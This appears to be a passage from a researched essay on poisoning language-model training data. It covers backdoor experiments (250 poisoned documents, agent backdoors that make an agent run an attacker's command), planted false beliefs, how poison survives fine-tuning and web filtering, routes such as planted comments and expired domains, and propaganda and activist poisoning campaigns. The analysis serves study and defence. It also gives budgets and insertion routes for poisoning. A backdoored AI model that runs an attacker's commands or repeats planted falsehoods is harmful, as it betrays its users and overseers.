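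In a model with billions of parameters, $h$ becomes a table with a row and a column for every parameter, so a program can only approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Engstrom and colleagues note that large networks don't meet this condition, so the estimates aren't guaranteed to be accurate. Their metagradients avoid the problem by following the actual training run, as the Shapley method does.

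Removing the documents with bad scores has helped modestly. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on the Pile, described earlier, it made training faster. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to choose fine-tuning examples for Gemma 2B, a small language model, from a pool of about 270,000. Training on the chosen examples instead of the whole pool raised accuracy from 41.2% to 42.5% on MMLU and from 35.2% to 36.7% on a set of reasoning tasks. An earlier selection method gained half a point on MMLU and nothing on the reasoning tasks.

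These gains do not prove that the rejected examples were harmful, because the method could also repeat the most useful examples, and it chose them using samples from the same tests. Engstrom and colleagues also saw signs of overfitting, which is unsurprising when a program adjusts 270,000 counts to fit a handful of test questions.

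## How much poisoned text would be needed?

The amount depends on the aim. In experiments, a few hundred documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and a few hundred thousand to a few million tokens shifted a model's answers on a narrow subject. General degradation would probably take more than a tenth of the training text, or hundreds of billions of tokens for a recent model. The backdoor figure is by far the best known, and people often quote it as if it applied to general degradation.

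### Backdoors

The figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute released in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

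They used three random seeds for each setting and also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, for a total of 72 models. Each model then continued 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end. The output was visibly broken if the trigger raised its perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

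The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. In Anthropic's published graphs, gibberish appeared in the two largest models after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and in the smallest after 150 to 250. If the share of poison determined success, the largest model would have needed about 20 times as many documents as the smallest. Giving the smallest model four times as much clean text made little difference to the number of poisoned documents it needed.

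Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They also found that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. They suspect that a model has to be updated on poisoned text a certain number of separate times before it learns the backdoor.

An earlier experiment points to a similar amount of text. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. With 0.1% poison, the models answered up to 100% of prompts with gibberish when the trigger was present. A rate of 0.001%, or 1 million tokens, still had a clear effect, but 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens, did not. The attack by Souly and colleagues began to work within that range, failing with about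 168,000 tokens and succeeding with 420,000, although it used a different kind of poison.

### What happened without the trigger

Neither team found that poisoning harmed the models' responses to ordinary inputs. Souly and colleagues found that without the trigger, the perplexity of the models' output stayed low and flat, however many poisoned documents the models had been trained on. They also tested one German-switching model on eight benchmarks after training it on five batches of only poisoned passages (5,120 in total), then 995 clean batches. Its scores were between 1.0 point lower and 0.6 points higher than the original model's. Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish the output of clean and poisoned models when the trigger was absent, even at a poison rate of 0.1%.

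Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack gives a user nonsense only if the trigger appears in the prompt or in something else the model reads, such as a web page. They call the attack "denial of service", a computer security term for making a service unusable. The name suggests general impairment, and some later work treats the attack that way. For example, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) lists nonsense replies to certain phrases among attacks that degrade a model's quality.

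These tests could not have detected a very small drop in performance. Under the Chinchilla scaling law as published, replacing 420,000 of 260 billion tokens with worthless text would raise the loss by about 0.0000001 nats, far less than the variation between clean runs. The main experiment also had no matched clean models for comparison, since every model was trained on at least 100 poisoned documents.

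Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of human-looking text in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models to work as agents that run commands on a user's computer, and planted a backdoor that makes the agent run an attacker's command. Half of their poison designs used ordinary-looking prose, such as forum answers and manuals, that stated a false rule about which command a situation requires. The other half imitated chat transcripts. The poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion training tokens.

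The poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The gap was also less than one point at the two smaller sizes. About 100 million tokens of varied, misleading text therefore did no detectable general damage on these benchmarks. However, the averages combine both designs, and each size had only one clean run, so a loss of a few tenths of a point could have gone unnoticed.

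### Why the 250 figure does not carry over

In the earlier formula for $w(x)$, the poison's weight after a given context is the fraction of documents containing that context that are poisoned. A backdoor's effect therefore depends on the number of poisoned documents, while the effect on ordinary inputs depends on the poisoned share of the whole collection. The table applies the formula to 250 poisoned documents and invented numbers of clean documents.

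| Context | Clean documents with this context | Weight of the poison | Weight with ten times as much clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger phrase | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A rare subject | 750 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| A common opening phrase | 10 million | 0.000025 | 0.0000025 |

The clean text contains no examples of what follows the trigger, so a larger training set does not dilute the backdoor. A real model still needs a minimum number of examples to learn the association, which is why 100 documents failed. A common phrase also appears in millions of clean documents, and their number grows with the training set. To give the poison a weight of one half after such a phrase, an attacker would need 10 million documents. To degrade the model generally, an attacker would have to worsen its predictions in a huge number of common contexts at once, which would take a substantial share of the whole collection.

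In the invented example given earlier for Halder and colleagues' power law, a poison rate of 0.00016% would add only about 0.0002 nats of loss, even with a pessimistic exponent of 0.5.

### False beliefs on a narrow subject

An attacker who wants a model to repeat a falsehood without a trigger has to outweigh the true text on that subject, but not the rest of the collection. In the medical experiment described earlier, 1 million tokens of vaccine misinformation among 100 billion were enough to make a model's answers more harmful.

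Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, at about 40 tokens per parameter. They mixed in several amounts of short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without this added text did so 52–55% of the time.

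The next table compares models that read similar amounts of poison at very different shares. The token counts are calculated from the model sizes.

| Poisoned tokens | Model size | Share of training text | Shift towards the chosen company (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |

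The larger model was trained on 11 times as much text, but similar amounts of poison shifted both models by similar amounts. For a subject this narrow, the amount of poison seems to predict the effect better than its share of the training text. This is a little surprising, because a larger sample of the web also contains more ordinary text about the two companies. Perhaps very little of that text compares them directly. The larger model may also learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because model size and training length increased together.

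The poison worked even without a conspicuous format. At a rate of 0.1%, plain questions and answers without any labels shifted the models by 17 to 20 points, about as much as imitation chat transcripts did. But there were only 40 short texts for each pair of companies. If each was about 50 tokens long, training on 284,000 poisoned tokens repeated every text about 140 times.

### What later training removes

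An attacker needs an effect that survives the later stages of training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on good answers and then trained them to favour better answers over worse ones. Three of their four attacks with 0.1% poisoned text survived this. After a trigger, the models still produced gibberish or repeated confidential instructions from the prompt. Without a trigger, they still favoured planted claims when comparing products or facts, such as which of two mountains is taller. The fourth attack was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, but they had not reliably learned to do so before the later training, so its failure is not evidence that later training removes backdoors.

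The agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues was even more durable. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. In the 4-billion-parameter model, prose poison with an everyday trigger, a file path containing a company's name, succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning and 92.7% after two further stages, the last of which rewarded the agent for completing tasks. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the success rate after those stages was only 10.5%.

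The preferences planted by Graf and colleagues mostly faded. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, fine-tuning on clean conversations cut the shift from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. The test used only 20 comparisons for each pair of companies, so a shift of 2.6 points could easily be chance. The agent backdoor may have lasted better because clean text almost never contains its trigger, but that would not explain why the false beliefs in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues survived.

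Targeted training can quickly weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a backdoor that made it switch to German, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. These examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, so a developer would need to know about the backdoor to write them. The team did not test whether the 250-document backdoor survives realistic later training.

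### The budget for a full-size model

Developers of the largest commercial models rarely disclose how much text they train on, but some open projects do. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes French and English models with up to 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The table uses 4 trillion tokens as the total and lists the measured effects beside each share. The last column gives the increase in loss from displacement alone, calculated from the Chinchilla law as printed.

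| Share of 4 trillion tokens | Poisoned tokens | Effect measured in smaller experiments | Largest experiment behind it | Displacement alone (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001% | 420,000 (250 documents) | None at this share, but the same number of documents planted a backdoor | 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | negligible |
| 0.001% | 40 million | Gibberish after a trigger (Zhang and colleagues); preference between companies shifted by 3–11 points before fine-tuning (Graf and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | negligible |
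| 0.1% | 4 billion | Agent backdoor with up to 92.7% success; ordinary benchmarks within one point of the clean model (Hu and colleagues) | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 0.00003 |
| 1% | 40 billion | No visible loss on four classification tasks from random tokens (Ru and colleagues) | 124 million parameters, 8 billion tokens read repeatedly | 0.0003 |
| 10% | 400 billion | Loss up by 0.009 nats from half-scrambled documents (Subramanyam and colleagues) | about 100 million parameters, 10 billion tokens | 0.004 |

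Every row is an extrapolation to a much longer training run, and the last two are the most doubtful because the models were so small. Godey and colleagues note that Souly and colleagues also used much less text than developers now do. To help other researchers study poisoning at a realistic scale, Godey and colleagues planted harmless triggers and made-up facts in the training text of their own models.

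General degradation would take an enormous amount of poisoned text, and the predicted harm is small. Even if half of the 4 trillion tokens were worthless, displacement would raise the loss by only about 0.026 nats. An attacker with a smaller share would need text far more harmful than worthless text. The optimised images described earlier cut a classifier's accuracy by 14 points when they made up 2.5% of its training set. The same share of this training run would be 100 billion tokens, and nobody has demonstrated prose that harmful in pretraining.

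Getting the poisoned text into the training set is a bigger obstacle than its cost. The medical researchers' estimate of under $100 for 40,000 articles of about 500 tokens each implies a cost of at most $5 per million tokens. At that price, 40 million tokens would cost $200 and 400 billion would cost $2 million. But 400 billion tokens is 800 million such articles, all of which would have to enter the training set.

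### Fine-tuning sets

A fine-tuning set may hold only thousands of examples, so even a large share of it is a small amount of text. In the experiments on unlearnable text described earlier, 200 altered questions in a set of 1,000 severely damaged a model's performance on a science test. It took about 1,000 poisoned functions in a set of 100,000 Java functions to cancel one model's gain from training. These are the lowest counts for any loss of ordinary performance, but the losses were only in the skill being trained.

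For backdoors, the count again matters more than the share. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the German-switching backdoor reached a success rate of 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted a formula of this form to the results:

$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{b^{k}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the set, $k$ is the number of poisoned examples, and $b$ is a constant slightly below 1. Solving for $k$ shows that a set 100 times larger needs only about 17% more poisoned examples for the same 80% success rate, whatever the value of $b$. Cutting the learning rate sixteenfold had a much bigger effect, raising the number needed from 20 to 90.

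However, the number of poisoned examples does not always determine the effect by itself, because adding clean data can weaken an attack that uses close to the minimum number. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which models learned to answer a person called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples and batches of 128, Qwen3 8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. With 500, adding more clean examples weakened the effect once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the effect persisted even among 400,000 clean examples, at a success rate of 42–62%.

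Clean examples can also strengthen a backdoor, since they show the model when not to use it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, with the training set size fixed, the share of German answers rose and then fell as the poisoned fraction increased.

Comparing a poisoned model only with the original can falsely suggest that the poison caused general harm. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and its accuracy on 100 easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%. When they used 1,000 clean examples instead, it fell to 50%. Some of the drop occurred because the training examples had taught the models to write free text rather than pick a letter.

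### Late training and small collections

Poison near the end of training is followed by less clean text that could weaken its effect, but the learning rate is usually lower by then. Souly and colleagues separated these influences by using the same learning rate to poison three checkpoints of one Pythia model, taken from about a quarter of the way through pretraining to almost the end. All three learned the backdoor after four fully poisoned batches, so the amount of earlier clean text made no difference. Further clean training then slowly weakened the backdoor. In fine-tuning with a learning rate that fell steadily towards zero, poison at the very end had little effect.

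Many developers finish pretraining on a smaller, carefully chosen mixture. If this were the last 1% of a 4-trillion-token run, it would hold 40 billion tokens. An attacker who could get text into that mixture would need 4 billion tokens to poison 10% of it, a hundredth of what it would take to poison 10% of the whole run. In the brain-rot study, just 1.22 million tokens of bad text did damage when they filled an entire late stage of training, although clean web text did much of the same damage.

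Small specialist collections are vulnerable for the same reason. In the *Layer of Truth* experiments, the models gave some of the planted false answers even at the lowest poison rate, which came to about 1.2 million tokens or less. Graf and colleagues point out a similar risk for languages with little text online, because an attacker can more easily supply a large share of that text.

### Are larger models more sensitive?

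The evidence from backdoors and other targeted attacks mostly suggests that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned already trained models from several families on poisoned data. Larger models were more susceptible in most families, but the Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. They found no strong evidence that the effect of model size weakened at lower poison rates.

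Later pretraining experiments gave mixed results on the effect of model size. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect only for the attack that makes a model repeat confidential instructions, which worked better in larger models. The trend was much stronger for the agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues. After all the later training, its success rate with prose poison and the everyday trigger was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, even though all three models read the same number of poisoned tokens. A more capable agent may also be better at carrying out any learned instruction, including a malicious one.

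For false beliefs, the effect of model size seems to depend on the stage of training. Graf and colleagues found that a poison rate of 0.1% shifted models' beliefs by about the same amount at every size before fine-tuning, but larger models lost more of that shift after fine-tuning.

The results described earlier conflict on how model size affects general degradation. Mohri and colleagues found that junk harmed larger models less, but Halder and colleagues found that larger models were more sensitive to high rates of poison. No published experiment appears to have measured general degradation in a model with tens of billions of parameters, so the effect of size at that scale is unknown.

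## What happens to poisoned text placed on the web?

A published page enters a training set only if a crawler finds it, a program extracts its text, and the text passes filters that discard most of the web. The token budgets given earlier include only text that gets through all three steps, so an attacker would have to publish far more.

### From web page to training text

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows their links to find more. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. It adds roughly 2 billion pages a month, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the areas they want crawlers to avoid, but crawlers can ignore it.

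An extraction program takes the main text from each page's code and leaves out menus, buttons and other surrounding elements. Rule-based filters then discard pages from blocked sites and pages with unusual lengths, too many symbols or a lot of repetition. A language filter discards pages in languages the developer doesn't want. A quality filter, usually a small model trained to recognise text that resembles Wikipedia or teaching material, scores the remaining pages, and the developer drops those with low scores. Deduplication removes extra copies of the same document.

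Finally, the developer decides how much of the training mixture comes from each source. If source $i$ supplies a share $w_i$ of the tokens, and a share $\varepsilon_i$ of its own tokens is poisoned, the poison rate of the whole mixture is

$$\varepsilon = \sum_i w_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

If a web crawl is 80% of the training mixture and 0.01% of the crawl is poisoned, its poisoned text makes up 0.008% of the mixture. A specialist source that is only 2% of the mixture contributes more poisoned text, 0.02% of the mixture, if 1% of the source is poisoned.

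These filters measure the form of a text, not whether it is true. Random characters have the wrong word lengths, symbols and letter patterns, so any of several filters can catch them. The sentence "At sea level water boils at 62 °C" differs from a true one by a single number, and none of the filters checks whether that number is correct.

Graf and colleagues measured this difference at a further step that some developers use, in which a language model rephrases crawled pages in clear prose before training. They planted each of four kinds of text in about 260 to 310 pages, had GPT-4o-mini rephrase the pages paragraph by paragraph, and checked what was left of the planted text.

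| Planted text | Part checked | Still there after rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | Trigger and characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | Repeated wording | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | Answer | 70.0% |
| A fluent claim that one company is better than another | Claim | 65.3% |

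Rephrasing removed nearly all the gibberish and most of the triggers, but about two thirds of the fluent false claims remained, because a rephrasing model is meant to preserve the meaning of a text, even when it is false. Rephrasing therefore protects well against backdoors with odd triggers, but much less well against planted beliefs.

### Planted comments

An attacker doesn't need to own a website, because many sites let visitors add text below an article. Graf and colleagues built a method called HALFLIFE to estimate how much text planted in this way would reach a training set. It multiplies three probabilities:

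$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page accepts comments}) \times P(\text{comment extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes the filters})$$

They examined 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of pages with comments, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers of about 37 words. They then ran the pages through the extraction and filtering steps used for Dolma 3, a public training dataset. They posted nothing on live websites, but they confirmed on private copies of WordPress, the most common blogging software, that a posted comment appears in the extracted text.

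The table, calculated from their survival rates, follows one million crawled pages.

| Step | What it removes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for comments | Pages without any | 34,000 |
| Text extraction | Comments dropped along with page furniture | 24,400 |
| Rule-based filters | Blocked sites, odd lengths, repetition, too many symbols | 7,000 |
| Language filter | Pages not in English | 2,800 |
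| Quality filter | Pages that score too low for their topic | 1,300 |

About 0.13% of all crawled pages, or about 4% of those with comments, could carry a planted comment into the training set. Deduplication made no difference.

Whether a comment survives filtering depends mostly on the page around it, because the filters score whole pages. After extraction, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues do not consider this difference significant. Repeated attempts to get more planted comments through the filters produced no significant improvement.

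The 0.13% may be too high. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% let visitors comment without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the rate would fall to about 0.03%. The simulation also left out spam filtering and human moderation, which remove many comments before a crawler reaches the page.

The rate could be higher for some developers. The language filter removed 60% of the pages that reached it because they were not in English, and a developer who trains on many languages would keep a lot of them. Dolma 3 is only one pipeline, and commercial developers may filter more or less strictly.

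Earlier experiments planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get that many into the final set. But the 250 documents in the earlier experiments held about 420,000 tokens, while 250 of these short comments would hold only about 12,500. Matching the number of tokens would take about 8,400 surviving comments, so the attacker would have to post more than 200,000, which is still feasible with automated posting.

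Suppose an attacker left one such comment on every page with comments in a monthly crawl of 2 billion pages. Of the 68 million comments posted, about 2.7 million would survive, with a total of roughly 130 million tokens, or 0.003% of a training set of 4 trillion tokens. To poison a tenth of the set, the attacker would need about 3,000 times as much text. Comments could carry enough text for a backdoor or for false claims on a narrow subject, but not enough to cause a general loss of ability.

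Online advertisements were useless for planting text. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because scripts load them later and Common Crawl doesn't run scripts. When the researchers ran the scripts on 10,000 pages, most of the advertisements appeared in sealed frames that an extraction program cannot read, and none of the readable text came from advertisers.

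Developers could remove comments before filtering, give less weight to pages that anyone can write on, or compare copies of a page from different crawls to see what visitors have added. Site owners could require accounts or limit how fast people post.

### Tampering with known sources

Attackers can use comments to reach many unknown pages, but they can also alter sources that developers are known to use, as Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023. Some large collections of captioned images are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images separately. If the owner of a listed address lets it expire, someone else can buy it and change what later users of the list download. According to IEEE Spectrum, the team calculated that in 2022, $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such collections. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images.

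Their other demonstration concerned Wikipedia, which developers usually train on in the form of periodic snapshots. A malicious edit can end up in a snapshot even if editors soon undo it. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, which limits how much text an attacker could add this way. The attack matters more for false claims, since developers and readers both tend to trust Wikipedia.

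The team found no evidence that anyone had carried out either attack. The image collections are also a poor guide to the cost of altering a text collection, because a developer who trains on Common Crawl downloads stored copies of pages, not whatever is at their addresses today.

### Propaganda in Common Crawl

The best evidence that deliberately misleading text enters crawls comes from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 Russian propaganda websites that copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

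DFRLab found that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site grew much faster than the archived part, so incomplete crawling alone kept a large share of its text out of the archive.

If the 40,000 articles average 500 tokens, they contain 20 million tokens, or 0.0005% of a 4-trillion-token training set. In the experiments described earlier, smaller amounts shifted a model's answers on narrow subjects. DFRLab expects the articles to skew future models' answers on matters of interest to Russia, which is plausible for subjects few others have written about. It has not been able to test this because the training data of the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

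The network's output is still tiny compared with the amount of text needed to degrade a model generally. At the same length per article, its entire 2024 output would be 1.8 billion tokens. At that rate, it would need more than 200 years to poison a tenth of the 4 trillion tokens, even if curation removed none of its articles.

DFRLab also tested whether Llama had memorised older propaganda by asking it to continue articles from their openings. The model completed a January 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had saved it at least 17 times that year. Llama also reproduced text, including a company's telephone number, from press releases distributed through Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms.

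The model could not reproduce text from another site, Reliable Russian News, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The site was part of a Russian operation called Doppelgänger. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archived pages do not always reach a model. That is surely true, but the test is weak evidence for it, because a model can learn from a page without being able to reproduce it. Many of Glassbridge's own news pages could not have reached a model through Common Crawl, because scripts load their text and the archive contains only the pages without it.

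Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the preferences that Graf and colleagues had planted, so DFRLab is too pessimistic in some cases when it says that only full retraining can repair a model that has learned from poisoned text.

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi reports a much bigger count. He searched Common Crawl for 306 addresses linked to the network and found nearly 2 million documents for 2024 alone. He also found 21,998 documents in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a training collection that Nvidia had already filtered. The rate there was 30 per million documents, compared with 2 per million in the low-quality part.

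These numbers probably include articles from ordinary newspapers. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and well-established papers in Ukraine and Slovakia have it in their names. About two thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and some dated from 2013. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of them as hardcore propaganda. The higher rate in the high-quality part may therefore mean that the filter favours professional journalism. It would also favour propaganda written in the same style, but the counts don't measure how much of that there was.

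### Looking something up is not learning it

Many reports of "poisoned training data" actually describe retrieval, in which a chatbot with access to a search engine looks up web pages and adds their text to the user's question before it answers. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so a false answer drawn from a page goes away when the page disappears or the search engine stops returning it. Text in the training data does change the parameters, and its effect remains when search is off.

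*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, February 2026) relays a journalist's account of a hoax. The journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, citing a championship that did not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries above Google's search results repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

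No company trains and releases a new model in a day, so the chatbots must have looked the page up. They also seemed to treat the claim more seriously after the journalist added that it was not satire, as one would expect if they were reading the current version. A reader commented on Schneier's post less than four hours after it appeared, quoting an answer from another chatbot, Grok, that already mentioned Schneier's blog.

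Reports on the Pravda network also confuse retrieval with training. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard, whose study drew attention to the network, as saying that it infiltrates the "retrieved data" of chatbots, but Meduza's headline refers to training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy also says that the articles enter training data, then cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots echoed the network's claims a third of the time. That finding is good evidence about what chatbots look up but provides very little evidence about what the models learned. The two routes can overlap, though. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles, which chatbots look up and developers also use for training.

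In June 2026, Reddit posts claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies after the vice president bit him. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the death as fact for a time, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (2026) gives another example, in which Google's summaries as late as February described a cat called Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath, who wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese.

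Search results may now contain deliberate errors. Nozzle, which tracks websites' search rankings, claims that Google has given some automated visitors complete but wrong pages of results since 20 September 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers* puts the share at up to 25% at first and 5–11% a day since October. Google says only that it is acting against abuse, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning*. If Nozzle is right, chatbots that rely on scraped Google results would give worse answers, but their models would not get worse.

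### Campaigns against the crawlers

Some campaigns aim at training. Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to damaging text. On its website, the group agrees with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and states that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that an anonymous member told The Register, a technology news site, that regulation cannot stop a technology that has already spread around the world, so "what's left is weapons". The member also said that those involved work for large American AI companies.

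The text behind the links is computer code with errors in it. A sample appeared in *Poison Fountain*, a thread that atomic128 started on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. The sample is meant to calculate how large the Earth looks from a satellite. It gives the Earth's radius as 7,381 km, when the correct figure is about 6,371 km, and it subtracts the satellite's altitude from the radius instead of adding it.

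The user who posted the sample argued that such mistakes are hard to see at a glance, but running the code quickly reveals this one. The wrong sign makes the program try to take the arcsine of a number greater than 1, which has no real value, so it stops with an error for any satellite in low orbit. A developer who tests code before training on it would catch this mistake, but not one that makes the answer slightly wrong.

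The finding about 250 documents prompted the project, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026). That finding concerned a backdoor, which needs a trigger, but the project's faulty code has none. One participant in the Hacker News thread noticed this mismatch and asked what measurable goal the text could achieve. Another said that a language model writes new code for each visitor, so the samples differ. This variety makes the samples harder to recognise as copies, but may also make them less harmful. In Krestnikov's mathematics experiments, varied errors did much less damage than one false rule applied consistently.

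Another group of tools traps crawlers in endless generated pages. A developer who goes by Aaron wrote Nepenthes after Facebook's crawler made more than 30 million requests to his site. He told Ars Technica, in *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, that he wanted to give robots.txt "teeth". Nepenthes leads a crawler through a maze of pages with no links out. The site owner can fill these pages with the output of a Markov chain, the simple text generator described earlier. Iocaine, a similar tool, also serves generated nonsense to crawlers, whereas Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth fills its maze with accurate text.

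If a crawler made 30 million requests to a trap and received 500 tokens each time, it would collect 15 billion tokens from a single site. However, collected text may not be used for training, and a developer can discard all the text from that site by blocking one address. Neither Poison Fountain nor the makers of these traps seem to have published figures on how much of their text has reached a training set.

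Other campaigns rely on volunteers. AdNews reported that a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the group's posts are clearly satire. The company also said its recent improvements block 23 million views of spam a day and have caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments.

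AI developers have published little about how well their filters handle such text. The clearest statement on volume is in Anthropic's announcement of the 250-document study. Anthropic says the usual assumption that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data is unrealistic, because for a large model this would require more poisoned text than is ever likely to exist. Anthropic used this argument to explain why a small, fixed number of documents is worrying, but it is also a reason to doubt that anyone could cause general degradation, which depends on the percentage.

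### Will filtering defeat the campaigns?

Critics in atomic128's thread expected filters to remove the poison almost without anyone noticing. They pointed out that search engines have removed machine-generated spam for about 20 years, and that large developers test whether new data improves small models before training a big one on it. One suggested that developers would use Poison Fountain's output to train better filters.

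The critics are very probably right that filtering would remove gibberish. Their case is weaker for fluent text with a few errors, because the statistical tests they mention look for unusual patterns of letters and words, and a wrong number in a normal sentence produces none. Testing data on small models would reveal a source that noticeably lowers performance, but it would miss a falsehood about one rare subject. The text most likely to pass these checks is therefore also the least likely to damage a model's general abilities.

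Supporters of poisoning do not need every page to get past filters. Some in the thread argued that the campaigns make curation more expensive, and one hoped that any period in which AI gets worse would allow more time for political action. Another compared developers to rats, saying that a rat careful enough to refuse every poison would starve. Others saw poisoning as a way to enforce payment, by giving real text to companies that pay and poisoned text to those that take it without asking.

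Higher costs are plausible, but nobody seems to have published an estimate. They might also fall on developers other than the intended targets. DFRLab expects smaller developers and those who release their models openly to be more exposed, because they rely more on public crawls and filter less thoroughly. Graf and colleagues add that open projects publish their sources and filtering tools, which an attacker can study. Large companies can afford more filtering and already own older collections of text, so a campaign against them could end up protecting them from competitors.

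Poisoning also raises ethical objections. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage, and a participant in the Hacker News thread asked what would happen if someone died after following bad medical advice from a poisoned model. Wilkowski shares the campaigners' anger about the use of creative work and the flood of machine-written text, but finds it hard to call poisoning resistance to either.

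### When filters remove good text

Poisoned text could also do harm indirectly, if developers respond with stricter filters that discard useful pages. Suppose 100,000 of a billion pages are poisoned, and a new filter catches 90% of them but also removes 1% of the good pages. The filter would remove 90,000 poisoned pages and about 10 million good ones, or about 111 good pages for each poisoned one.

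The earlier displacement formula can be used to roughly estimate the filter's effect. In the example with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, losing 1% of the useful text adds about 0.0009 nats to the loss. If the poisoned pages were merely worthless, keeping them all would have added about 0.000009 nats, so the filter would do a hundred times more harm than the text it was meant to remove. Both amounts are tiny, and a developer with spare clean text could replace what the filter removed. A developer might still want the filter, because a few thousand pages can seriously harm a model's answers about one disease or one company.

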